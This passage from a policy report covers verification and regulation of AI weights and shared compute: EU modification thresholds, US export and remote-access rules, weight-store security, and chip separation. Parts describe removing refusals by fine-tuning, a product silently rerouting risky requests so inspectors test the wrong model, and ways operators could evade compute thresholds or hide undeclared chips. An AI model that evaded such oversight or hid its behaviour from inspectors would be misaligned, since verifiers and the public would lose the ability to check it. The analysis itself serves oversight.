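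The original provider keeps its duties when someone makes a small modification to its model. The Commission shifts responsibility after a large modification because the original provider could not have foreseen the change in risk, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones. This is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights and can see what customers do with them. A company that has published its weights can predict that someone will remove the model's refusals, but it cannot stop them.

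A series of modifications can also avoid the test. If three companies in turn each add just under a third of the computation behind the model they received, the last version has about 2.4 times, or (4/3)³, the computation used to train the original, although none of them has crossed the threshold. Each estimate of computation is also allowed a 30% margin of error, so a reported ratio of 0.30 could be as high as 0.30 × 1.3 / 0.7, or 0.56. The Commission could still intervene in such a case, because the ratio is only an indication of the significant change it is looking for.

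Merging takes almost no computation, so it does not trigger the one-third rule. The Commission's guidelines still cover some mergers, because a merged model's total must include the compute used to train the original weights. For example, two separately trained models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the 10^25 threshold, but merging them produces a model above it, with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not specify who would be responsible for that model if the person who merged the files is not a provider.

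When one model is distilled from another, the count leaves out most of the computation behind the old model's contribution. If DeepSeek-V3 generated a trillion tokens of private training data for another model, at two FLOP per active weight per token, that would add about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP to the new model's total for the 10^25 test. The computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, about 45 times as much, would not count. A rule that included it would be hard to enforce, because developers often do not know what went into the models they learn from.

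Besides checking the ratio, a verifier could compare how the original and modified versions respond to a fixed set of dangerous requests. This would detect a small fine-tuning run that removed refusals, but only if the owner disclosed the modified version and the testers had thought of the relevant danger. The European ratio is best used to decide who must do the paperwork, and a verifier has little reason to stop monitoring a model just because it falls below that ratio.

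### One model under two sets of protections

A company can also change what a model does for its users without retraining it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved customers. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that the two are "the same model" with different levels of protection. Mythos 5.1 has looser protections for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain American organisations can use it.

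The arrangement dates from June, when Anthropic described Mythos 5 as Fable 5's underlying model with the protections lifted in some areas. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the American government. In the two models' system card, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without protections could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic made both judgements itself, and no outside body had a binding duty to verify them.

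According to TechSpot, Fable 5 silently passed many risky requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An inspector who asked Fable 5 dangerous questions might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 without knowing it. To learn what the shared weights can do, the inspector needs access to them with protections such as this rerouting switched off.

Oversight should probably apply to the weights for some purposes and to the product for others. A thief who copied the weights would get the same abilities whichever product the company used them for, so rules on storage and theft should cover every copy. Misuse depends on who can send requests and which filters apply, so each product needs its own checks. Approving the public version would give an inspector no reason to approve the restricted one.

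The European guidelines partly support this division. A provider cannot use protections it has added or plans to add to argue that its model lacks systemic risk, so the classification depends on the underlying model. The provider can still count those protections among its measures to reduce the risk. The one-third rule would not apply, because Anthropic provides both versions.

"The same model" may also be a loose description. If Anthropic had used extra training to make Mythos 5.1 refuse less, the two products would run on slightly different weights. An inspector could check by comparing hashes of the weight files, if the company gave it access to both.

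### American controls on exporting weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control weights directly through its AI Diffusion Rule, which added category 4E091 to the American export control list. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the category covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. Exporting these weights anywhere would have required a licence.

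The control exempted published weights, as well as unpublished models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. The exemption would therefore have widened automatically as published models improved. This approach avoids restricting what anyone can download, but it ties the limit to what the most permissive developer chooses to release.

The rule also dealt with descent. An unpublished model derived from a published one came under control if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If the total includes the additional training, the 25% test is the same as the European one:

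C_m > 0.25 × (C_o + C_m), which gives C_m > C_o / 3

American and European officials arrived at the same proportion for different purposes. The American test determined whether a model derived from an unrestricted model should be restricted, while the European test determines who is responsible for a derived model.

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), held in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, extended the control to 4E091 model weights produced in foreign data centres with chips that were themselves under American export control. Those weights stayed under control after fine-tuning or quantisation. This is close to the nuclear rule on material produced with safeguarded material, since the obligation passed from the chip to the model and then to modified versions of it.

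Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could have received controlled weights without a licence if the storage site met security conditions and was not in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials would normally have refused a licence for companies headquartered elsewhere.

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, required a company storing controlled weights to keep them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. The company had to vet its staff, have an accredited assessor certify its security every year, and log use of the weights, including fine-tuning and access by outside software. It also had to limit how fast each connection to the weights could send out data. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company could offer access only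 through a narrow interface, such as one that returns answers to questions.

The six-month limit is quite low. For a file the size of DeepSeek-V3's, it corresponds to

671 × 10^9 bytes / (182.5 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 43,000 bytes per second

or roughly 10,000 tokens of English text per second. A popular service sends out more than that, so it would have needed the narrow interface.

None of these requirements took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS (2025) announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The storage conditions would have become binding only in January 2026, so there is no record of how they work.

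A year later, on 12 May 2026, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule but had not completed the steps to repeal it. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge for themselves how much compliance risk to take.

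### What a shared store of weights needs

The abandoned conditions are still a useful starting point for a store that holds both safeguarded and unsafeguarded models. The dedicated-device rule keeps other organisations away from the weights, but it does not stop a single company from mixing regulated and unregulated work on the same devices. For example, the rule would not separate Fable from Mythos, because both products belong to one company.

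A company that stores weights for regulated and unregulated products together has to separate permission to use a model from permission to access its weights. Customers and most employees need only the model's answers, so the company can let them send requests without letting them read the weight file. The few people who can copy weights or switch off protections should need approval from someone outside the team that runs the unregulated product. Otherwise, an engineer on that team could copy the safeguarded model's weights through the unprotected part of the store.

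Logs should show who read the model weights, who fine-tuned them, and who changed the protections on a product. Records of changed protections matter when two products share weights, because a company could turn the restricted version into the public one, or the reverse, by editing a few settings. A verifier would want copies that the operator can't alter later. Checking the logs against what the chips did is a separate task.

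A register of copies is hard to keep. DeepSeek-V3 fits on two nodes of eight H100s each, so a cluster of 10,000 H100s serving only this model would hold 625 working copies in memory, in addition to the stored files and backups. The register would need the hash, location and parent of every stored version, including unfinished ones saved during training. Working copies come and go with demand, so for these it would be more practical to record which stored version each group of chips had loaded.

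Even a perfect register covers only the copies that the operator declares. An inspector can confirm that a listed file is where it should be, but not that nobody has copied it. Security therefore has to provide much of the assurance that accounting provides for uranium, and a verifier should examine the store's defences as closely as its records.

The European Commission already counts cyberattacks, theft of weights, and cases in which a model copies itself out among the "serious incidents" that providers of systemic-risk models must document and report. Reporting helps only if the provider notices the theft, which is another reason to limit how fast data can leave.

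### Holding weights in a few monitored places

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart want to monitor every running copy of certain models, which they consider difficult because the verifier must know about every copy. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely.

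If a mixed store keeps its weights inside a monitored site, the verifier no longer has to trace models derived from them around the world. Anyone who wants to fine-tune, merge or quantise the model must do so at the site, where the verifier can record the new version. This would make exact copies, fine-tuned versions and mergers much easier to follow, but not distillation, because the model's answers have to leave the site to be of any use and another model can be trained on them elsewhere.

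Another of their proposals, to group chips, could support this one. Each group, for example of 128 chips, would have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside, so it could answer text requests but couldn't take part in a large training run elsewhere. The slow link would also delay theft of the weights. At 1 megabit per second, copying out DeepSeek-V3's weights would take about 62 days, while the link could still carry some 30,000 tokens of text a second. A video-generation service would need a much faster connection and would lose most of this protection.

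Commercial developers would object to keeping a model at only a few sites. They serve customers from many data centres to reduce delays and to keep running when one fails, and putting a valuable model in two or three places makes each site a better target for spies or missiles. Unregulated customers at these sites would also work under close monitoring, unless the operator moved them elsewhere. These drawbacks might be acceptable for a few of the most dangerous models, but not for every model above a modest size.

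The technology is also unfinished. A verifier has to know that the model it tested is the one the company runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the weights secret from inspectors, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. They also list protecting weights from theft among the work that must start early, since most of the methods they review need years of development.

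The proposal depends most of all on when monitoring begins. If a copy of the weights leaves the site before then, the model may be beyond control even if the site is perfectly secure. A government would therefore do best to apply the rule before training starts, so that the first complete version of the weights is produced inside the monitored site.

### Weights already published

The American rule exempted the deliberate publication of model weights from all its security conditions for approved data centres. Those conditions could hardly have applied once thousands of people had the file. Under European law, a provider that openly releases a model with systemic risk still has the same duties as any other provider of such a model.

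A verifier could still track large modifications of published models, because these take many chips running for weeks, but it would miss the small modifications that are enough to remove refusals. Researchers are trying to make released models resist tampering, for example by keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. If that works, every copy of the model will have the protection, whereas a company's filters only cover the copies it runs itself. The protection has to be added before release, so it can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

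## How existing law treats mixed uses

Suppose a defence ministry, a hospital and a Chinese start-up all rent part of one European data centre full of American chips. Several laws apply there at once. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, American export controls regulate goods and some of the data centres that receive them, and a new Illinois law regulates developers. Whether one tenant's regulated work affects the others depends mostly on which of these things the relevant law regulates.

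### AI systems with military and civilian purposes

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* dates this wording to the final stage of the negotiations. The exclusion applies regardless of the type of organisation, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. One official justification is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

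Most mixed cases depend on the word "exclusively". Under recital 24 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system sold for both an excluded purpose and a civilian or law enforcement purpose falls within the Act, and its provider should make sure it complies. For example, if a company sells an army and a traffic authority the same software for finding vehicles in aerial photographs, the company has to meet whatever the Act requires of such a system. This is true even if the army accounts for 95% of its sales, because the Act sets no minimum civilian share. Compliance may take little work, since the heaviest duties apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk.

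The army's own use stays outside the Act. Recital 24 separates the provider's duties from the military's freedom to use the system, so the sale to the traffic authority does not let any regulator see what the army does with the software. But if someone uses a purely military system for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily, the Act applies to the system for that use.

A provider could avoid all this by selling the army a separate system, much as an operator can wash out a reprocessing plant between batches of fuel. But two AI systems can share the same weights, so a provider and a regulator could easily disagree about whether they are separate.

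In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius warns that the line between civilian and military AI is becoming "increasingly blurred" and that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. The second claim is a little too strong because recital 24 does address them, although a recital only guides the interpretation of the articles and is not binding. The first is harder to dispute, since some European companies develop military AI and also supply the police. Verfassungsblog makes the related point that the Act excludes national security but not public security, and the two are hard to tell apart. An intelligence agency and a police force using the same system against terrorism might reasonably disagree about whether the Act applied.

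Sharing chips does not change whether the Act applies to a system. If a hospital and a defence ministry run different systems on the same cluster, the Act covers the hospital's system but not the ministry's.

### Foreign products with American parts

American export law contains a true share threshold. BIS, the export control bureau, claims authority over American goods wherever they are, and over some foreign products that contain them. BIS's *Part 734*, a chapter of its regulations, exempts foreign products whose American content is "de minimis", or too small to matter. The test uses the percentage

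s = 100 × V_c / V

where V_c is the fair market value of the controlled American content and V is the fair market value of the whole product. For most destinations the product is exempt if s is 25 or less. For a few countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran and Cuba, the limit is 10. Above the limit, the entire product is subject to the American regulations. The exporter does not necessarily need a licence even then, because that depends on the product, its destination and its use.

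Take a German instrument that sells for $200,000 and contains $40,000 of controlled American electronics:

s = 100 × 40,000 / 200,000 = 20

The manufacturer can ship a $200,000 instrument containing $40,000 of controlled American electronics to Brazil without regard to the American export rules. If the buyer is in Iran, the rules cover the whole instrument, including the $160,000 of value with no controlled American content. If the electronics were worth $60,000, or 30 percent of the instrument's value, the rules would cover the shipment to Brazil too.

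The manufacturer could then build another $50,000 of its own equipment into the instrument, which would lower the percentage to 24 and exempt the product again. An operator can also lower the regulated share of a cluster by adding chips. This is harder with an instrument because a customer has to want the additional equipment. Raising the instrument's price instead doesn't work, at least between related companies, because BIS requires them to use the prices unrelated buyers would pay.

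American content counts in the calculation only if it would itself need a licence to go to the destination, so the same instrument might have 20% countable American content for one country and none for another. American technology used to design or manufacture the product does not count as part of it, but other rules may cover that technology. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes more than a dozen "foreign direct product" rules, which extend American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology, even if the goods never enter the United States.

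The de minimis rule covers nothing below the limit, whereas the nuclear reactor rule keeps a proportional part of the product under safeguards below its threshold. Exporters do the de minimis calculation themselves and keep a record of it. They must send BIS a one-time report and wait 30 days before relying on the exemption only for technology, such as technical know-how.

Some foreign-made goods are subject to the regulations if they contain any amount of certain American components or technology. These include computers above a certain performance that contain controlled American processors and are going to one of a group of countries that includes China. They also include certain types of chip-making equipment that contain a specified American integrated circuit and are bound for Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The same rule covers encryption technology that incorporates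 certain American encryption technology, and many products with American military or satellite parts when the destination is under embargo. BIS probably chose these contact rules because a cheap component can be essential to a dangerous machine, and a threshold based on a percentage of market value would miss it.

The de minimis test applies to products shipped from one country to another, so a data centre does not come under American export controls just because American chips make up 30% of its value. Each American chip in it remains subject to those controls, but its presence does not extend them to a Chinese chip in the next rack.

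### Data centres with several customers

Under the validated end-user programme, BIS approves a foreign company in advance, and suppliers can then ship controlled goods to it without applying for a licence each time. A general version has long covered companies in China and India. In October 2024 the Biden administration added a version for data centres, in which four government departments would decide on each application. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the departments could ask the applicant for a list of current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it from giving one.

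The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped the computing power that many countries could import. It also rewrote this programme. Companies based in the United States or a listed partner country could get a "universal" authorisation for sites in most of the world. Other companies needed a "national" authorisation for each country where they wanted to operate.

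BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) recognises that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips, manage digital security and use the computing. The owner of the chips had to apply for authorisation. If it could not vouch for everything, it had to name the other parties and might have to get written assurances from them. An operator that did not own the chips needed its own authorisation. The duties therefore depended on who controlled the chips, and a company with its own servers elsewhere in the building would apparently not have had to apply.

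A national applicant had to submit a customer list and update it twice a year, while a universal one did not. Any cloud provider had to explain how it managed its tenants' access and how much computing its end uses required. It needed permission to train one of the largest models (those above 10^26 operations) for a customer based outside the partner countries, but not to rent that customer chips for inference. BIS could inspect the operator's records on site, including usage logs. American officials might therefore learn a hospital's name because of where it rented its computing, but the programme did not require anyone to examine all the hospital's jobs.

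The Diffusion Rule also limited where a universal company could put its chips. It could have at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the partner countries, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with 400,000 identical chips could therefore put 100,000 outside the partner countries, with no more than 28,000 in any one country there. If it installed another 100,000 at home, the limits rose to 125,000 and 35,000. A share threshold for inspecting a cluster has the same weakness, because the amount it permits grows with the total. This did less harm in the Diffusion Rule, which was meant to keep most of the computing in friendly countries rather than to limit the total elsewhere.

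Little of the 2025 version survives. The guidelines, still unenforced, remained in the official code in July 2026, according to the eCFR contents list. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that a BIS rule released on 16 November formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and its data-centre programme. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the rule as immediately effective, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, which had not happened by 18 November. WilmerHale, a law firm, is probably more reliable on this question.

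It is also unclear whether the simpler data-centre programme of October 2024 will return once the 2025 amendments are gone. Katten treats the programme as part of the Diffusion Rule, but it predates the rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the general programme at the end of 2025, but that programme was still operating in 2026. Some of the abandoned ideas persist in individual licences. When BIS began to consider chip sales to China case by case, it required the recipients to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

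### Renting chips from abroad

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies did not treat renting out computing power as an export, because BIS had advised that a provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. BIS began to narrow this gap with guidance in May 2025. According to Morgan Lewis, it was a warning sign if a cloud provider could not confirm that its users were based outside China, and suppliers were expected to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

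The November 2026 rule goes much further. It uses a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or another restricted country. That is about 750 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

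The threshold is an absolute amount of regulated use, so the operator cannot avoid it by adding other customers. Suppose the Chinese start-up rents 800 chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100s. That is 8% of the cluster, but the 800 chips total 12.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. If the operator then orders 2,000 more chips for its hospital customers, the supplier needs a licence for those as well, because they are going to the same data centre. If the start-up rented 700 chips, it would not trigger the requirement, even if they were the only chips in the building.

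A customer could try to escape by renting 700 chips from each of several providers. Linked data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a single system, much as pooled sites do in the draft treaty from MIRI. Separate providers without such links appear to be a gap. Even 750 H100s can do a good deal. At 40% of peak speed they would match the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 in

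3.3 × 10^24 / (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.1 × 10^7 seconds

or about four months.

The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from restricted countries to identify their end users. If a data centre refuses to give a supplier information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. According to Katten, the rule applies beyond the direct customer to companies that train or provide models on behalf of a restricted company. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence in any case, except that recipients based in the United States can file monthly reports instead.

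Nvidia had tried a different kind of threshold earlier that month. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the company told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. If "business" means chips, the operator of a 10,000-chip cluster could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times the government's threshold. It could also take on more Chinese customers as the rest of its business grew.

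Courts may yet have to decide whether BIS has the authority to regulate remote access. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to grant it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026)). A milder proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

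Congress may settle the matter through the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, leaders of both chambers agreed in early December to attach two acts to the bill. The AI Overwatch Act contains provisions on remote access by Chinese AI companies, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or monitor the inventory. Neither had become law. Tracking would help show that a chip was still in Malaysia, but not who was using it.

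### Developers above a certain size

Under Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, whether an AI developer must undergo an audit depends on the company's size. If two developers run similar jobs on a shared cluster, the larger one could need an audit when the smaller one does not. The cluster's operator cannot change this by adding chips or moving work to another building, since neither changes the size of its customers.

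Company size is much easier to check than use of a cluster, because it requires no access to chips or workloads. It is a poor measure of what a developer can build, however. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the seven weeks on 2,000 H100s that could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 would cost

2,000 × 24 × 49 × $2 ≈ $4.7 million

A fairly small company could raise that much. A size test is easier to defend as a way to spare small companies the cost of an audit than as a way to find the most dangerous training runs.

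### The triggers compared

These laws bring in very different amounts of neighbouring activity:

| Law | Duty attaches to | Trigger | What comes in | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI system | Any civilian or law enforcement purpose | The provider's duties for the system | Military use, and other systems on the same chips |
| US de minimis rule | Exported product | Controlled content above 10% or 25% of value, or any amount for some goods | The whole product | Products at or below the limit |
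| Validated end-user programme, 2025 version | Data centre | The chip owner's application | The owner, the operator and, to a lesser degree, their customers | Neighbours with their own servers |
| US remote-access rule | Chips sent to a data centre | More than 12 million TPP for restricted companies | Advanced chips bound for that data centre | Smaller rentals and commercial recommender systems |
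| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Company size | The developer's audit | Other users of the same cluster |

The remote-access rule comes closest to regulating the whole pool, because one customer's use can affect the supply of chips for everyone else in the data centre. But the result is that the supplier needs a licence and faces questions about who the customers are. The rule does not let inspectors examine the hospital's workloads, and the other four laws do not allow this merely because a regulated user shares the hospital's cluster.

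The de minimis rule has the trigger most like the nuclear 0.3 ratio. It works tolerably well for instruments because their parts stay together and have a market price, but a cluster's mix of uses can change within minutes. That may be why American officials chose an absolute quantity instead of a percentage for rented computing.

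## Keeping regulated and unregulated computing apart

If an operator never mixes regulated and unregulated work, nobody has to calculate what share of the work is regulated. Putting the two in different buildings separates them most completely. Cheaper arrangements use separate clusters in one building, fixed groups of chips within one cluster, or the same chips with only software separating customers. Chips or data can still cross the boundary in all four arrangements, so a verifier still has to check it.

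### Four degrees of separation

With separate sites, each building has its own chips, power supply and network connection. The verifier mainly needs to know that no chips enter or leave the regulated building unrecorded. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest sending all equipment through gates that both sides monitor, a method with a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaty. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require a coalition body to approve each transfer of AI chips and would allow inspectors to watch it. The verifier also has to monitor the cables, because weights can leave over a network link. A fast enough link would also let the two buildings train one model together despite being separate.

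Two clusters on one site have separate chips and network switches but share a building, and usually its power and cooling. Checks at the site's gate no longer help much, because a technician can wheel a server from one hall to the other without passing through it. The verifier would need cameras pointed at the chips and a list of chip identities to check against the racks. If a regulated chip turns up in the unregulated hall, the verifier has to find out when it moved and what it has been used for since, which can't be learned by counting chips. If the clusters share storage, both could also read the same weight files.

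In a fixed partition, the operator permanently assigns certain chips in a single cluster to regulated work and restricts their links with the rest. The 128-chip groups with slow outside links that Scher and Thiergart propose could serve as partitions. Inspectors could examine the network equipment and install cameras to check that nobody changed the cabling, without reading the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think this is highly feasible within a year. To move chips across the boundary, the operator would have to rewire them, and inspectors would have to check the new layout.

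Commercial clouds normally separate jobs with software that assigns chips to each job and stops customers from reading one another's data. But this gives a verifier little protection against the provider, who controls the software and can give a chip to another customer within minutes. Chips move between regulated and unregulated work all day, so the verifier needs a record of every assignment and some independent evidence that the record is true, for example from tapping the network or rerunning samples of the work. The provider also has to clear a chip's memory at each change, or the next job could pick up data left by the previous one.

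### Advice against sharing a building

Scher and Thiergart recommend building data centres only for AI work, with no other computing in them. One reason is that a verifier can compare the electricity a data centre uses with what its declared chips should need. Their figures imply about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server, so 10,000 of them need about 13 megawatts. Suppose, as an illustration, that the same building holds ordinary servers that use between 4 and 6 megawatts depending on demand. The verifier cannot explain 2 megawatts with any confidence:

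2,000 kilowatts / 1.3 kilowatts per chip ≈ 1,500 H100s

The operator could run about 1,500 undeclared chips at times when the ordinary servers were quiet, and the building's total would still look normal.

Baker and colleagues likewise warn that each additional kind of equipment behind a meter adds error. Measuring each AI chip separately would avoid this but might require redesigning the servers, whereas a few standard meters can cover a whole building. Metering the power to each server would be a reasonable compromise, and would make sharing a building less of a problem if inspectors also looked for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

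Shared buildings also make enforcement harder. In an emergency, the simplest way to stop a forbidden training run is to cut the power, but this would also shut down any hospital record or payment systems in the building. The operator could instead unplug only the AI chips and prove it on camera. Scher and Thiergart give the example of showing the chips stacked on a table rather than installed in racks.

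They also advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. Inspectors who come to count chips might see things the host country has good reason to hide. The host would then restrict or refuse their visits, and the verifier could not easily tell whether the host was hiding a military secret or a forbidden training run.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both recommendations as high and estimate that each would take one to two years to design and implement. A high rating means they know of no major technological obstacle, and it assumes political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of their ratings. Governments can clearly build separate data centres, but the rating gives little indication of whether they would pay for them.

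The matching clause in the MIRI draft is weaker. Countries would "aim to avoid" placing AI chips in declared facilities with "non-ancillary" hardware that is not for AI. This wording presumably allows the ordinary processors that support AI chips. The draft cites the START I treaty, which made monitoring easier by keeping long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. But according to its notes, separation is "not strictly necessary", because AI chips often share buildings with other computers today and moving them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building. That seems right for existing data centres, but the case for separation is stronger for new ones, where the owner has nothing to move.

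Both documents recommend separating AI chips from other computers, which is different from separating regulated from unregulated AI work. A building that contained only AI chips would satisfy both documents, even if half the chips trained a regulated model and the other half ran a retail chain's chatbot.

### Fewer, larger facilities

The MIRI draft would also reduce the number of sites inspectors have to visit. Countries could not spread their AI chips over so many sites that monitoring became infeasible, and they would have to consolidate further if the coalition's technical body asked. One suggested standard is that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

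Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could start consolidating early by offering tax incentives to universities and start-ups that move small stocks of chips into large data centres. According to the notes to the MIRI draft, the US government might be able to force the move under its constitutional power to take private property, if it paid compensation.

However, consolidation can make it harder to keep regulated and unregulated computing apart. If fifty small firms move their chips into one large facility, inspectors have one building to visit instead of fifty, but that building now holds chips from fifty owners doing different kinds of work. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by requiring that every AI chip in the building be monitored. Under an agreement that regulated only some AI work, consolidation would reduce the number of sites but increase the mixing within each, so each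 site would need partitions or good records.

### Other work on AI chips

AI chips can also do non-AI work, such as simulating the weather. Putting AI in separate buildings does not settle how to handle this work, because it uses the same hardware. Baker and colleagues list several options but do not rate them or estimate their costs.

The operator could move the unregulated work to non-AI chips, either general-purpose processors (CPUs) or chips designed for a single task (ASICs). This gives the clearest separation, since a verifier only has to confirm that the hall used for that work contains no AI chips. However, simulations that suit a GPU can take much longer on CPUs, and designing an ASIC can be expensive and makes sense only for a large and unchanging task. The move also frees AI chips for other jobs, so the verifier still has to account for those chips.

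Another option is to do the same task with a neural network, the type of program behind current AI models, so that the verifier can treat the task as AI work. A weather service might accept this because neural networks can produce useful forecasts, but an engineer who needs an exact calculation might not.

If the work stays as it is, the verifier could use a checking method designed for that task. Scher and Thiergart give cryptocurrency mining as an easy case, because its results take a lot of computation to find but are quick to check. Few other tasks have this property. The verifier could also classify a job as non-AI from its code, from how data moves between chips, or perhaps from the layout of the cluster. The operator could also let inspectors look at work that is not sensitive. This is probably the cheapest option for much academic research, but it would not work for a company's secret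 designs or a defence ministry's simulations.

### What separation costs

Customers who share a cluster can use each other's spare chips, but a regulated and an unregulated customer can't do this if their computing is kept apart. In the following invented example, a regulated developer trains mostly at night and an unregulated company serves users mostly by day, with each period lasting 12 hours.

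| Period | Chips the developer needs | Chips the company needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Night | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

A shared cluster needs 10,000 chips, enough for the busier period. Two separate clusters need 8,000 and 7,000, or 15,000 in all. In general, if R and U are the regulated and unregulated demand at any moment,

Extra chips = max(R) + max(U) − max(R + U)

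which here gives 8,000 + 7,000 − 10,000 = 5,000. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the extra chips would cost roughly $156 million. Average use would fall from 95% of the chips to 63%. If both customers had their peaks at the same time, the formula would give zero and separation would waste no chips.

A fixed partition leaves as many chips idle as using two buildings, because in both cases chips can't switch between regulated and unregulated work overnight. Software separation leaves none idle, which is why cloud providers prefer it. Separate buildings also need their own network equipment, storage, backup power and maintenance staff, and the verifier must provide cameras and inspectors for each regulated building.

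Separating regulated from unregulated computing would also take time. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to consolidate their chips in declared facilities, but notes that this could require new data-centre capacity. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for data centres without other computing. If both estimates are about right, many chips would spend the first year of an agreement in mixed buildings, and inspectors would need a way to monitor them there. The MIRI draft also considers a staged timetable, with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents due in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could then start with the largest sites, but a dishonest government would have more time to hide the smaller ones.

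Concentrating chips in a few places helps enforcement, because other countries can watch them more easily and disable them if necessary. Scher and colleagues argue that a government that expects this is less likely to break the agreement. But concentration also makes a fire, a power failure or an attack more damaging. Unregulated customers would bear part of that risk if their chips had been moved to these sites only to make inspection easier.

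### Whether the unregulated part still needs oversight

The main attraction of separation for unregulated customers is that inspectors might leave them alone. Whether they can depends on what the unregulated chips are able to do. In the invented example, the company has 7,000 chips in its own building and needs only 1,000 of them at night. At 40% of peak speed, the 6,000 idle H100s could perform

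6,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 43,200 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

in one night. If they had fast enough links to train together, they would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in ten nights, and nothing at the regulated site would look unusual. Separation would also have made this easier. The shared cluster had no spare chips by day and only 1,000 at night.

India's first nuclear test, which used plutonium from facilities outside safeguards, is a similar case. Keeping those facilities separate protected the safeguarded plants' records of nuclear material but did not limit activity at the facilities outside safeguards. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk from AI chips depends on how many are unmonitored, not on their share of the total.

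Restricting the links between unregulated chips would help, but less than one might expect. A single group of 128 H100s, completely cut off from all others and running at 40% of peak speed, would reach the limit in

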